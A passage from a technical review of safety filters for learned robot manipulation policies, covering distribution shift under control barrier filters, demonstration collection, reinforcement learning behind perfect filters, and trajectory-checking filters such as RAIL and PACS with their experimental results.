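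Huang and colleagues express this with two distributions over states: $p_0(s)$ for the demonstrations and $p_{\mathbb S}(s)$ for the filtered robot. Training makes the policy $\pi^\theta$ accurate on average over $p_0$. Finishing the task under the filter requires a small value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_{\mathbb S}}\Big[D\big(\rho^*(\cdot\,|\,s)\,\big\|\,\pi^\theta(\cdot\,|\,s)\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho^*$ is a distribution of actions that complete the task, and $D$ measures how far the policy is from it. The gap between $p_0$ and $p_{\mathbb S}$ is the intervention-induced shift.

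Imitation policies drift away from their training data even without a filter, because each small error changes the next state. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, study cases where the error over a run of $T$ steps is at least about $C^T$ times the error on the demonstrations, for some $C > 1$. With $C = 1.1$ and 50 steps, that is a factor of about 117. They restate a result by Simchowitz and colleagues that, for some systems in which disturbances grow unless a controller corrects them, every learning algorithm that sees only the expert's own runs has this problem, so only different data can help. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the demonstrations include small mistakes and the recoveries from them.

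Robot arms are often easier. If the policy commands positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them, disturbances die out, and Zhang and colleagues prove that executing actions in chunks then prevents errors from growing exponentially. But these results probably don't cover a filter's correction. Unlike a small random disturbance, it pushes in much the same direction for as long as the obstacle is there, and it may move the gripper much further than recording noise would.

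Römer and colleagues saw the shift on a robot. Across three simulated tasks, their diffusion policies had an average success rate of 70% without a safety filter and 4% with a CBF filter. On a real arm sorting blocks next to a person, the success rate was 43% with the CBF filter and 80% with a filter that only brakes along the planned path. Plots of the gripper's position showed that the CBF filter pushed it out of the region covered by the training data. When the policy did recover, it usually took a few seconds.

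### Two hundred demonstrations, recorded three ways

Huang and colleagues tested whether different demonstrations would help. Their method, InteR-VLA, changes only the recordings used for fine-tuning, not the filter or the model architecture. They fine-tuned two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, to put a sponge into a basket and push a drawer shut with a real Franka Panda arm. An obstacle stood on the direct path in every trial.

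Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations. Fifty of these were direct motions that all the policies shared. The other 150 were of one kind:

- ordinary: more direct motions, with obstacles nearby but not in the way;
- varied: no obstacles, but curved paths and paths offset to the left or right;
- avoidance: an obstacle in the path, which the demonstrators passed above, on the left or on the right.

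The table gives the share of 20 trials that succeeded. The filtered robot never collided, so success and safe success are the same in the last three columns.

| Task and model | No filter, ordinary: success | No filter, ordinary: safe success | Filter, ordinary | Filter, varied | Filter, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
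| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Without a filter, π0.5 finished the sponge task in six of 20 trials and hit the obstacle in all 20. The filter prevented every collision, but the robot finished only once. Its average score for partial progress fell from 0.38 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most runs failed early. After training on varied demonstrations, the same model finished 13 trials with the filter on.

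Some of the drop from six successes to one has causes other than unfamiliar states. The unfiltered robot could hit the obstacle and still finish the task, but the filter prevents such runs. Some filtered runs may also have ended in a deadlock, with the policy aiming straight at the obstacle. A policy that has learned curved paths is less likely to aim that way. The experiment therefore shows that varied demonstrations help under a filter, but not how much of the gain comes from familiarity with states off the direct path.

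The filter harmed GR00T N1.5 less than π0.5. On the sponge task with ordinary demonstrations, GR00T N1.5 finished eight of 20 trials with the filter and seven without it. Varied demonstrations raised the count with the filter to 15. By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a gap as large as 8 to 15 about one time in 20, and a gap as large as the 1 to 13 for π0.5 less than once in 1,000. The differences between varied and avoidance demonstrations are too small to interpret with 20 trials per condition.

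Every policy had the same number of demonstrations, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gains. When Huang and colleagues added 50 demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still achieved a safe success rate on the sponge task of 0.50 with varied demonstrations and 0.60 with avoidance demonstrations, compared with 0.05 with ordinary ones. The rate also rose as the avoidance demonstrations went from showing one way around the obstacle to two and then three, with the total held fixed.

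Some of the benefit carried over to a task with no avoidance demonstrations. Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task. It closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials, compared with 5% for a policy trained only on ordinary demonstrations.

They also tried obstacles that were up to twice as wide or 1.3 times as tall as those in the recordings, of a new type, or in a new place. In every setting and with both models, varied and avoidance demonstrations each beat ordinary ones by at least 0.20. Avoidance demonstrations did not always beat varied ones. With GR00T N1.5 on the sponge task and obstacles in new places, the safe success rate was 0.70 for varied demonstrations and 0.65 for avoidance. In the hardest tests, π0.5 faced two obstacles at once in the sponge task and an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped object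 in the drawer task. It finished at least 55% of these trials with varied or avoidance demonstrations, but with ordinary ones it finished only 0% of the sponge trials and 5% of the drawer trials.

### Switching the filter off

Policies that do well behind the filter are still unsafe without it. Huang and colleagues ran the π0.5 sponge policies unfiltered and counted the trials without a collision:

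| Demonstrations | Familiar obstacles, no filter | Unfamiliar obstacles, no filter | Either, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Avoidance | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Even the better policy collided in one out of five trials, and in half of the trials when the obstacles changed. The policy did not learn to avoid obstacles reliably from demonstrations of people steering around them.

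The 150 varied recordings contain no obstacles, so they can hardly have taught the policy to react to one. The 0.80 for varied demonstrations probably arose because offset and curved motions often happen to pass beside the obstacle's position. If so, the filter also had less to correct in the filtered trials, and some of the improvement came from fewer interventions rather than from better behaviour after them.

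### What the coverage proposition proves

Huang and colleagues support their method with a short piece of theory. If a share $\beta$ of the demonstrations comes from a new collection scheme with state distribution $p_\nu$, the combined data has the distribution

$$p_{\mathcal D'} = (1-\beta)\,p_0 + \beta\,p_\nu$$

They measure the distance between distributions by total variation, $\mathrm{TV}(q,r) = \int |q(s)-r(s)|\,ds$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. Their proposition is that for any $\beta > 0$,

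$$\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu,p_{\mathbb S}) < \mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_{\mathbb S}) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \mathrm{TV}(p_{\mathcal D'},p_{\mathbb S}) < \mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_{\mathbb S})$$

Adding new demonstrations brings the training data closer to the filtered runs if they resemble those runs more than the ordinary demonstrations do.

This follows from the triangle inequality, which gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\mathcal D'},p_{\mathbb S}) \le (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_{\mathbb S}) + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu,p_{\mathbb S})$$

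The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old distance and a smaller one, so it is less than the old distance. The argument holds for any three distributions, so it does not depend on the robot, filter or policy.

The argument therefore depends entirely on whether the premise is true. Suppose the gripper can be on the direct path, to its left, to its right or above it. The ordinary demonstrations stay on the direct path, and the new ones are split evenly between left and right. If the filtered robot spends 40% of its time on the direct path and 30% on each side, the ordinary demonstrations are at distance 1.2 from it and the new ones at 0.8, so the premise holds. A mix with 150 new demonstrations out of 200 is at distance 0.3.

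The filter may instead lift the gripper over the obstacle, so that the gripper spends the other 60% of its time above the path. The new demonstrations are then at distance 2.0. Mixing them with the ordinary demonstrations gives a distance of 1.5, which is worse than the 1.2 for the ordinary demonstrations alone.

Nobody can check before deployment which case applies, because $p_{\mathbb S}$ depends on the policy, the filter and the surroundings. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their advice to vary the path is a sensible guess at how to satisfy the premise. The proposition also treats $p_{\mathbb S}$ as fixed, but a policy trained on new data takes different paths and so reaches different states under the filter. The unfiltered trials suggest that this effect is large.

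The premise also depends on what counts as a state. Huang and colleagues include the camera images. Every test trial had an obstacle in the path, but the varied recordings show none. As long as the cameras can see the obstacle, the two sets of images don't overlap, the distance is 2, and the premise fails. The premise can hold only for a coarser description of the state, such as the gripper's position, which leaves out things the network can see. The proposition is therefore a poor explanation for the success of the varied demonstrations, although the trials clearly show that success.

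Finally, good coverage doesn't ensure success, because a policy may train on states like those it will meet and still learn the wrong actions for them. Variety can even make learning harder. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that a policy can learn less well when demonstrators move at different speeds, and that pointless pauses in the recordings also do harm. It is probably best to vary the paths while keeping the speed consistent.

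### Practising with the filter running

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. If the filter runs during training, the agent encounters the filter's corrections and their consequences, and can learn to finish the task despite them.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) proves that training in this way does not reduce performance in the long run. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest control-invariant safe set. An action is safe in state $s$ if every next state it could lead to lies in $\Omega^*$, and $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of all such actions. A perfect filter $\phi$ leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. In the filtered environment, the agent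 proposes $a$, but the next state and the reward are those of $\phi(s,a)$.

The theorem makes three claims:

- During training, the state never leaves $\Omega^*$, whatever the agent proposes.
- A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one.
- If a policy's expected long-run reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails.

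The proof appears in an extended version of the paper, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). Write $Q(s,a)$ for the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The central step is

$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal A} Q\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) = \sup_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a)$$

The outputs of a perfect filter are exactly the safe actions, so an agent that proposes any action and lets the filter correct it has the same options as an agent that picks only from the safe actions. The best achievable value therefore satisfies the same recursive equation in both cases. That equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal.

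Training must start inside $\Omega^*$, the rewards must be bounded, and the dynamics, rewards and filter must not change over time. The agent must also explore enough of the filtered environment for its algorithm to converge. Finally, the filter must be perfect, which is the hardest condition to meet.

The CBF filter from the shelf example rules out some safe actions. With 5 cm of clearance, it limited the gripper to 0.1 m/s, even though an arm that follows velocity commands exactly could move at 0.3 m/s for another 0.02 seconds and still stop in time. By the same argument as in the proof, an agent that trains behind this filter can approach the best policy that the filter permits, which may be slower than the best safe policy.

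Oh and colleagues tested their result on a simulated car in two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. A perfect filter is impractical to compute exactly beyond about six state dimensions, so they approximated one with neural networks. One version of the filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car reached a known safe state, such as a standstill. With this version, there were no violations in five training runs per task, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of training without a filter. In one of the tasks the agent also learned faster, probably because the filter prevented much useless unsafe exploration.

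The theorem describes the limit of training, not how long an agent takes to reach it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) describe a problem with filters that choose the nearest safe action, which they call action aliasing. Near the shelf, proposals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m/s all become 0.1 m/s and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell that 0.2 was the closest to being acceptable. In an example with a simulated quadrotor, the policy settled on an unsafe proposal whose corrected version was not the best safe action.

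A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, usually proportional to the square of the correction's size. This encourages the agent to propose safe actions. However, as Markgraf and colleagues point out, it also changes the training objective, so the agent is no longer optimising for exactly the optimum in the theorem by Oh and colleagues.

Policies can also come to depend on the filter they trained with. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained agents to cross a plane with obstacles and tested them on 1,000 random layouts. An agent trained with a filter reached its goal in 98.8% of the layouts with the filter and in 38.7% without it. An agent trained without a filter reached its goal in 51.4%. When the filter-trained agent was also rewarded for proposing actions that needed no correction, its success without the filter rose to 92.7%.

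### Why imitation gets only the safety half

A perfect filter keeps a robot with an imitation policy in the safe set, as in the theorem. The theorem's claim about performance doesn't apply here, because it assumes a policy that is already close to optimal in the filtered environment, and imitation from fixed data gives no reason to expect such a policy.

Reinforcement learning can find such a policy because it trains on data from the filtered environment. When a detour doesn't help complete the task, the agent receives little reward and changes its behaviour. Ordinary demonstrations contain no detours caused by a filter, and the imitation loss doesn't measure whether the filtered robot finishes its task. Recording more of these demonstrations reduces the average error under $p_0$ but leaves the policy's behaviour elsewhere as uncertain as before.

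*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) compares the two kinds of policy behind the same filters. One is a diffusion policy trained on 200 safe trajectories, the other a reinforcement-learning policy trained by trial and error. The most protective filter intervened in about 38% of steps for both:

| Policy | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
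|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | off | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | on | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Diffusion, from demonstrations | off | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Diffusion, from demonstrations | on | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The filter prevented more failures for the diffusion policy, but most of those runs ended with the task unfinished. For the reinforcement-learning policy, about two thirds of the prevented failures became safe successes. Trial and error had probably exposed that policy to many more states than 200 good demonstrations could, although the two policies also differ in other ways.

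Operators could bring filtered states into imitation data by recording their demonstrations with the filter running, but Römer and colleagues note that the large existing data sets were not made that way. Zhang and colleagues discuss older methods in which an expert repeatedly specifies what to do in the states that the learned policy reaches. Using these methods on a filtered robot would sample $p_{\mathbb S}$ directly, but someone would have to repeat the work whenever the policy or the filter changed. The varied demonstrations of Huang and colleagues are much easier to collect because recording them requires neither a filter nor a trained policy, but only running the filtered robot shows whether they cover the right detours.

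## Checking the plan and keeping a verified stopping motion ready

A filter can avoid pushing the robot into unfamiliar positions by never changing the robot's direction. It either lets the robot move as the policy planned or stops it. A moving robot cannot stop instantly, so the filter has to check a stretch of the plan in advance, together with the stopping motion that might follow.

### One step of the plan, and the stop after it

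The filter divides the motion into short time steps. For each coming step, it takes the policy's intended motion and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the robot to a standstill from the end of that step. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) calls this combination a monitored trajectory. If no part of it could lead to a collision, the robot executes the intended step, and the filter stores the braking manoeuvre as its failsafe trajectory. Otherwise, the robot executes the failsafe trajectory stored one step earlier.

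To decide what is clear, the filter computes reachable sets. For a system with possible starting states $X_0$ and possible inputs $U$, the reachable set at time $t$ is

$$\mathcal R(t) = \{\chi(t; x_0, u(\cdot)) : x_0 \in X_0,\ u(\tau) \in U \text{ for all } \tau \le t\}$$

where $\chi$ is the state that the system reaches from $x_0$ under the inputs $u$. For the robot, this set allows for errors in following the planned motion. For a person, it allows for measurement error and for every movement up to an assumed maximum speed. The filter then works out the occupancy $\mathcal O([t_a,t_b])$, the region of space that a body could fill at some moment between $t_a$ and $t_b$. A monitored trajectory passes if

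$$\mathcal O_{\text{robot}}([t_i,t_{i+1}]) \cap \mathcal O_{\text{person}}([t_i,t_{i+1}]) = \varnothing$$

for every short interval from now until the robot stands still.

In general, nobody can compute these sets exactly, so the software computes larger sets that contain them. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) encloses each arm link and body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly test whether two capsules overlap. If the larger sets don't overlap, the exact sets don't either, but the robot may stop unnecessarily when only the larger sets overlap.

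If a gripper moves towards a person's hand at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 0.1 seconds and 2.5 cm to stop. In that time, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s, the limit that Thumm and colleagues take from a machine-safety standard, covers 16 cm. A filter that checks every millisecond can therefore let the gripper continue until the hand is about 19 cm away. A filter that checks only once per half-second chunk would have to reject the chunk whenever the hand was within about 1.2 m. For this reason, Thumm and Althoff run the learned agent and the filter at different rates: the agent chooses a new goal about five times a second, while the filter checks the motion about 250 times a second. They also plan the intended motion with low acceleration limits but let braking use the motors' full capacity, which shortens the stop.

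### The proof by induction

The claim is that, at the start of every step, the filter has a failsafe trajectory that begins at the robot's current state and stays clear until the robot stops.

The robot starts at rest in a safe position, so its first failsafe trajectory is to stay there. Suppose the claim holds at the start of some step. If the new monitored trajectory passes the check, its intended part and its failsafe trajectory are both clear. The robot executes the intended part and arrives at the start of the new failsafe trajectory. If the new monitored trajectory fails the check, the robot follows the old failsafe trajectory for one step, and the rest of it is still a clear path to standstill. The claim therefore holds at the next step in both cases, and the robot only executes motions that have passed the check.

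The second case is why the filter uses reachable sets. The filter cleared the old failsafe trajectory using older measurements, and the person has moved since then. The trajectory is still valid because the reachable set used in that check already covered every movement the person could have made. A check against a forecast, such as the hand continuing in a straight line, would not support the induction.

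As with a predictive filter, a late check does no harm, because the robot follows the stored plan. *Physical AI* describes a related safeguard that gives each action chunk a validity lease. Once the lease expires, the system withholds the chunk unless it passes a new check.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) uses the term "recoverable set" for the states from which the fallback keeps the robot safe. A filter with a failsafe trajectory tests whether the state at the end of the next step is in this set by planning a stop from there. It does not need a formula for the set because it tests only that one state. Unlike the predictive filters described earlier, it does not look for the closest acceptable action.

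The induction assumes that standing still is safe. A person can still walk into a stationary arm. Thumm and Althoff accept this, in line with an industrial robot standard, so their guarantee is that the arm will not be moving when it and a person touch. For some tasks, standing still is unsafe. For example, an arm that stops halfway through pouring hot water keeps pouring. The designer would need a different safe end state for such a task, such as a stationary arm with the jug upright.

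### What hard constraints cost an imitation policy

Thumm and Althoff trained their agent by reinforcement learning with the filter running. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, notes that the filter improved the learned policy because collisions no longer cut training episodes short. Imitation policies are not trained with the filter running. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how a filter that enforces hard constraints affects their task performance.

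The diffusion policy used with RAIL plans 32 actions, and the robot executes the first 8 or 16 before the policy plans again. RAIL checks the actions the robot will execute, then searches for a failsafe motion that starts where they end. The search covers only a few parameters, such as one per joint, and its objective can favour motions close to the policy's plan. The failsafe motion ends in a stop, but before then it can leave the policy's path or even make progress towards the goal.

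The check has to cover the time between actions too. A diffusion policy outputs a list of separate arm positions, and an arm can be clear of a wine glass at two consecutive positions and still hit it in between. Jung and colleagues therefore compute a region that contains everything the arm sweeps through. They cut the plan into intervals of length $\delta$ and bound how far each joint $j$ can turn within one:

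$$|q_j(t) - q_j(t_i)| \le \delta\,|\dot q_j(t_i)| + \tfrac12\,\bar a_j\,\delta^2$$

Here $q_j$ is the joint angle and $\bar a_j$ is its maximum acceleration. As the joint turns through this range, the point $(\cos q_j, \sin q_j)$ moves along an arc, which the software encloses in a rectangle. The joint's rotation matrix depends linearly on the cosine and sine of its angle, so the rectangle gives a set of matrices that contains every rotation in the range. The software combines these sets from the base to the gripper to get a region that contains each link throughout the interval.

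The rectangle adds up to $1-\cos(\Delta/2)$ metres of empty space per metre of link for a turn of $\Delta$ radians. With a one-metre link, that is about 12 cm for a turn of 1 radian and 1.2 mm for a turn of 0.1 radians, so using short intervals keeps the check from rejecting too many safe motions. Jung and colleagues estimate $\bar a_j$ from the demonstrations and add a small margin, so the bound fails if the filtered policy moves a joint much more abruptly than the demonstrators did.

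Jung and colleagues first tested RAIL in a simulated maze, where the policy steers a point mass by applying forces. In the medium maze, the diffusion policy reached the goal in 100% of runs, but in only 15% without touching a wall or breaking the speed limit. With RAIL, it reached the goal safely in 97% of runs and took about 11% more steps. The failsafe planner alone never collided, but it reached the goal in only 58% of runs because it does not plan far enough ahead. They also trained a classifier to recognise unsafe actions and used it to steer the denoising, which raised safe success only to 18%. Results in a larger maze were similar, with 95% for RAIL and 49% for the planner alone.

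The 15% figure is weak evidence about diffusion policies in general, because Jung and colleagues deliberately handicapped theirs by training it on data that included collisions and introducing the safety rules only at run time. The maze experiment does show that a policy that plans well but ignores the walls can work together with a planner that avoids the walls but fails to find the goal.

In the second test, which was harder for the filter, a simulated arm had to pick a can out of clutter and put it in a bin, using policies trained on 184 safe demonstrations. The filter raised the diffusion policy's rate of safe success from 58% to 68%, but lowered the rate from 62% to 58% for ACT, another imitation policy that outputs action chunks. Without the filter, the diffusion policy finished the task in 78% of episodes and ACT in 74%, partly by shoving the clutter aside. With the filter, the diffusion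 policy's episodes took nearly twice as long, 1,385 steps instead of 723. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy and the filter often opposed each other.

They also trained eight versions of each policy with different settings. The table shows the percentage-point change in safe success when they added RAIL.

| Policy | Actions executed per plan | Worst | Best | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
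| Diffusion | 8 | +4 | +16 | +9.25 |
| Diffusion | 16 | −14 | +10 | +2.25 |
| ACT | 8 | −4 | +8 | +2.00 |
| ACT | 16 | −18 | +4 | −7.20 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that hard constraints can sometimes improve a policy's performance, and that the best policies tend to lose the most, since some scored well only by violating the constraints. The evidence for individual policies is weak. If each one ran for 50 episodes, as in the main comparison, the standard error of a single change is about 10 points, so chance could explain much of the spread within each row. The mean for diffusion with eight actions is more convincing because all eight versions improved. The project page for *RAIL* gives only gains of 9.25 and 2 points, which are the means for the shorter setting.

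Shorter pieces probably help because the filter approves or refuses each piece as a whole. If the twelfth action would hit the bin, the filter refuses a 16-action piece, but it can approve an 8-action piece, after which the policy plans again from a new position.

### What happens after a refusal

In one pick-and-place episode, the diffusion policy repeatedly proposed unsafe plans for reaching the can through a tight gap before one passed the safety check. It then proposed several more unsafe plans before finding a safe way out with the can. Random sampling may have helped, because every call starts from fresh noise and so gives a robot at a standstill a new proposal. Jung and colleagues did not test this explanation.

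Suppose a share $p$ of the chunks that the policy could draw from its current position would pass the check. If the position does not change and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ draws passes is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$, ten draws are enough in 65% of cases and thirty draws in 96%. Redrawing can also switch routes. Bhattacharya and colleagues blocked one of two equally likely routes in a two-dimensional toy problem, and redrawing moved most of the blocked samples to the open route.

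If $p$ is zero, for instance because the policy has learned only the blocked route, drawing more samples won't help. A chunk that passes the check can also lead to such a position. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calls such a chunk a safe dead end, because it violates nothing but leaves this policy with no chance of finishing the task safely. A different controller might still finish from there.

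RAIL's recoveries may also come from its failsafe motion, which can move the robot, so the next call may start from a different position as well as from different noise. The results for ACT fit the idea that fresh noise matters, because ACT in its usual form has no randomness at run time and gained less from the filter. But the two policies differ in many other ways. A direct test would reuse the same noise after every refusal and check whether the robot still recovered.

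*Pre-VLA* (2026) is designed to resample when its checker rejects an action chunk, but the checker is a neural network, so an accepted chunk has no formal guarantee. Thumm and Althoff also resample when their agent picks a goal that collides with the table. They draw the replacement uniformly from all possible actions, which ensures that they eventually find a safe one but ignores everything the agent has learned.

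### Braking along the path

RAIL assumes that obstacles stand still. In a test on a real arm, with wine glasses and stacked blocks as obstacles, the filtered policy did the task safely, although Jung and colleagues give no success rate. Checking and computing a plan took 0.42 seconds on average. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 67 cm in that time, so this version would be far too slow near people.

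Römer and colleagues built their filter, path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), for surroundings that move. They presented it at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026. It works in four stages:

1. The policy outputs a chunk of desired joint movements. PACS adds them up from the current joint angles to get a series of waypoints.
2. A planner computes the fastest trajectory that passes through all the waypoints in order and respects limits on joint position, velocity, acceleration and jerk.
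3. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter measures where people and objects are and checks the next small step of this trajectory, followed by a complete stop.
4. If the check passes, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it moves one step along the last cleared stop.

The stop follows the same path as the plan. If $q(s)$ is the path, with $s$ measuring progress along it, the joint velocities are

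$$\dot q = q'(s)\,\dot s$$

and braking only reduces $\dot s$. All joints slow down by the same factor, so the arm passes through the same positions it would have passed through anyway. In the earlier shelf example, the barrier filter turned the gripper from 18 degrees off straight ahead to 45. Braking along the path to the same forward speed, 0.1 m/s, would also cut the sideways speed to 0.033 m/s, and the direction would stay at 18 degrees. Once the person moves away, the robot speeds up again from a position that it would have reached in any case.

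The second stage exists because earlier filters of this kind accepted one goal at a time and planned to stop there. With an action chunk, the robot would have to either stop at every waypoint or skip some. *VLPSA* (2026), which uses a barrier function, also turns the chunk into a continuous trajectory before filtering it, on the grounds that filtering each action separately can let errors build up until the robot no longer follows the policy's plan.

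If a policy observes its own speed, braking might produce observations unlike its training data, because demonstrators rarely stop halfway to an object. PACS therefore leaves velocity out of the policy's observations, which consist only of camera images and joint angles. Römer and colleagues didn't apply this strictly in simulation, where the policy received the positions of the gripper and objects at the last two time steps, from which a network can infer speed. The simulated policy still worked under braking, so keeping the robot on its path may matter more than leaving out velocity.

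### No contact, or only gentle contact

PACS can enforce either of two rules. Under the first, the robot must be at a complete stop before anyone can touch it. This suits a robot that works next to people, but it would make it impossible to take an object from someone's hand. The second rule permits contact below an energy limit:

$$\mathcal O_{\text{object}}(t) \cap \mathcal O_{\text{robot}}(t) = \varnothing \quad\text{or}\quad T_{\text{robot}}(t) \le T_{\text{safe}}(t)$$

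where $T_{\text{robot}}$ is the robot's kinetic energy and $T_{\text{safe}}$ is a threshold for pain or injury. With $T_{\text{safe}} = 0$, this turns into the first rule.

The threshold depends on the body part and on whether the robot could trap it. For a hand, Römer and colleagues allow 0.265 joules if the hand can move freely and 0.014 joules if the robot could clamp it against something. For contact near the eye, the limit is 0.001 joules. If the moving part of the arm acts like a mass of 3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 42, 10 and 3 cm/s.

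The difference between the first two numbers makes it worth checking whether clamping is possible, and Thumm and colleagues use the reachable sets for this too. For example, they rule out clamping against a table if the hand cannot reach the table during the interval, if the gap between arm and table stays wider than the hand, or if every part of the arm that matters is moving away from the table. If no test succeeds, the stricter limit applies. Without these tests, the robot would have to treat every contact as clamping. An earlier version in *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), the simulator that Römer and colleagues later used, slowed the robot to 5 mm/s before any contact.

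The energy rule limits only the first impact. If the robot stops while pressing a person's hand against a table, it keeps pressing, and Thumm and colleagues leave that case to a separate controller that reacts to contact. The rule also counts only the robot's energy, so it does not cover someone who swings an arm into the robot.

### Results with people nearby

Römer and colleagues tested PACS on a real arm in three tasks. The robot took a block from a person's hand, put a forkful of food into the mouth of a printed face, and sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table. They used a diffusion policy for all three tasks and also tested SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model with a flow-matching output, on the handover. Each row of the results table covers 30 trials.

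| Task and policy | Rule | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Time in violation, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion | no contact | 0.77 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion | limited energy | 1.00 | 0.97 | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | limited energy | 0.77 | 0.80 | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion | limited energy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 85% |

With PACS, there were no violations, so the success and safe success rates were the same. Without it, the policies violated the constraint in every trial, and their safe success rate was zero. Römer and colleagues count a collision event whenever reachable sets overlap, so the robot can violate the constraint without hitting anyone if it moves too fast at a place the person could reach in time. Without the filter, avoiding contact depended on people not making sudden movements.

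The success rates with and without PACS differ by at most three points in every row. With 30 trials per condition, a true difference of ten or even fifteen points could go unnoticed in any single row. But the averages over all four rows (0.79 without the filter, 0.80 with it) make a large loss in success rate unlikely.

On the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also ran the barrier filter discussed earlier, which succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% for PACS. By Fisher's exact test, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 100. Successful runs took an average of 36 seconds with the barrier filter and 33 with PACS, so going around the person did not save time. Each check took 0.64 milliseconds to compute with the barrier filter and 0.20 with PACS.

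### The conversion cost more than the braking

The simulated tests show a drawback unrelated to safety. In three separate tasks, a diffusion policy had to lift a cube, move a can and fit a square nut over a peg while a ball moved across the tabletop in preset patterns. The table gives success rates over 100 trials per task.

| Controller | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, unsafe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
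| PACS with its checks off, unsafe | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Barrier filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Path braking, one action at a time, no contact | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| PACS, no contact | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, limited energy | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Switching the checks on changed the average score from 0.70 to 0.69 or 0.72, so braking had almost no effect. But the policy scored 0.91 with the original, unsafe controller. It lost 21 points when Römer and colleagues connected it to the PACS pipeline, before the filter had stopped the robot at all. Most of the loss came from the nut task, which needs the most precision.

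They attribute this to the conversion from gripper positions to joint angles. The simulated policy outputs gripper positions, which the original controller follows directly. PACS plans in joint angles, so a solver has to convert each position first, which introduces small errors. Those errors could plausibly make a nut miss its peg, but a difference in timing may also have contributed. The original controller executed eight actions from each chunk at 50 milliseconds each, while with PACS the simulated policy executed two at 100 milliseconds each. Chi and colleagues had found that executing too few actions per chunk makes a diffusion policy's motion inconsistent.

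On the real arm, the policies output joint movements from the start, so no solver was needed and the loss disappeared. When Römer and colleagues ran the sorting task without a person, the policy succeeded in 93% of trials both with its usual controller and with PACS. PACS also shortened the average run from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds, because its planner moves the arm as fast as the joint limits allow. Anyone who puts this kind of filter behind a policy should therefore train the policy to output the quantities the filter checks.

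The barrier filter used the same joint-space interface, so the conversion affected its result too, and its 0.04 should be compared with 0.70 rather than 0.91. The drop is still very large, but it may partly reflect this particular filter and these demonstrations. In trials by Huang and colleagues, success rates for a VLA with a barrier filter ranged from 5% to 90%, depending on which demonstrations the model was trained on.

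In the row for single actions, path braking without the planner did as well as PACS on the cube but scored 0.26 on the can, where PACS scored 0.80. The planner matters because stopping on the path is only useful if the robot follows the policy's path accurately.

### An obstacle that stays where it is

Braking keeps the robot on its planned path but delays it. If the robot is reaching for something on a conveyor belt and waits two seconds for a person to pass, the arm resumes from a position familiar to the policy, but the object has moved. The policy then has to adapt to a combination of arm and object positions that may not appear in its demonstrations. Römer and colleagues didn't test such a task, and their handover and sorting tasks allow for waiting.

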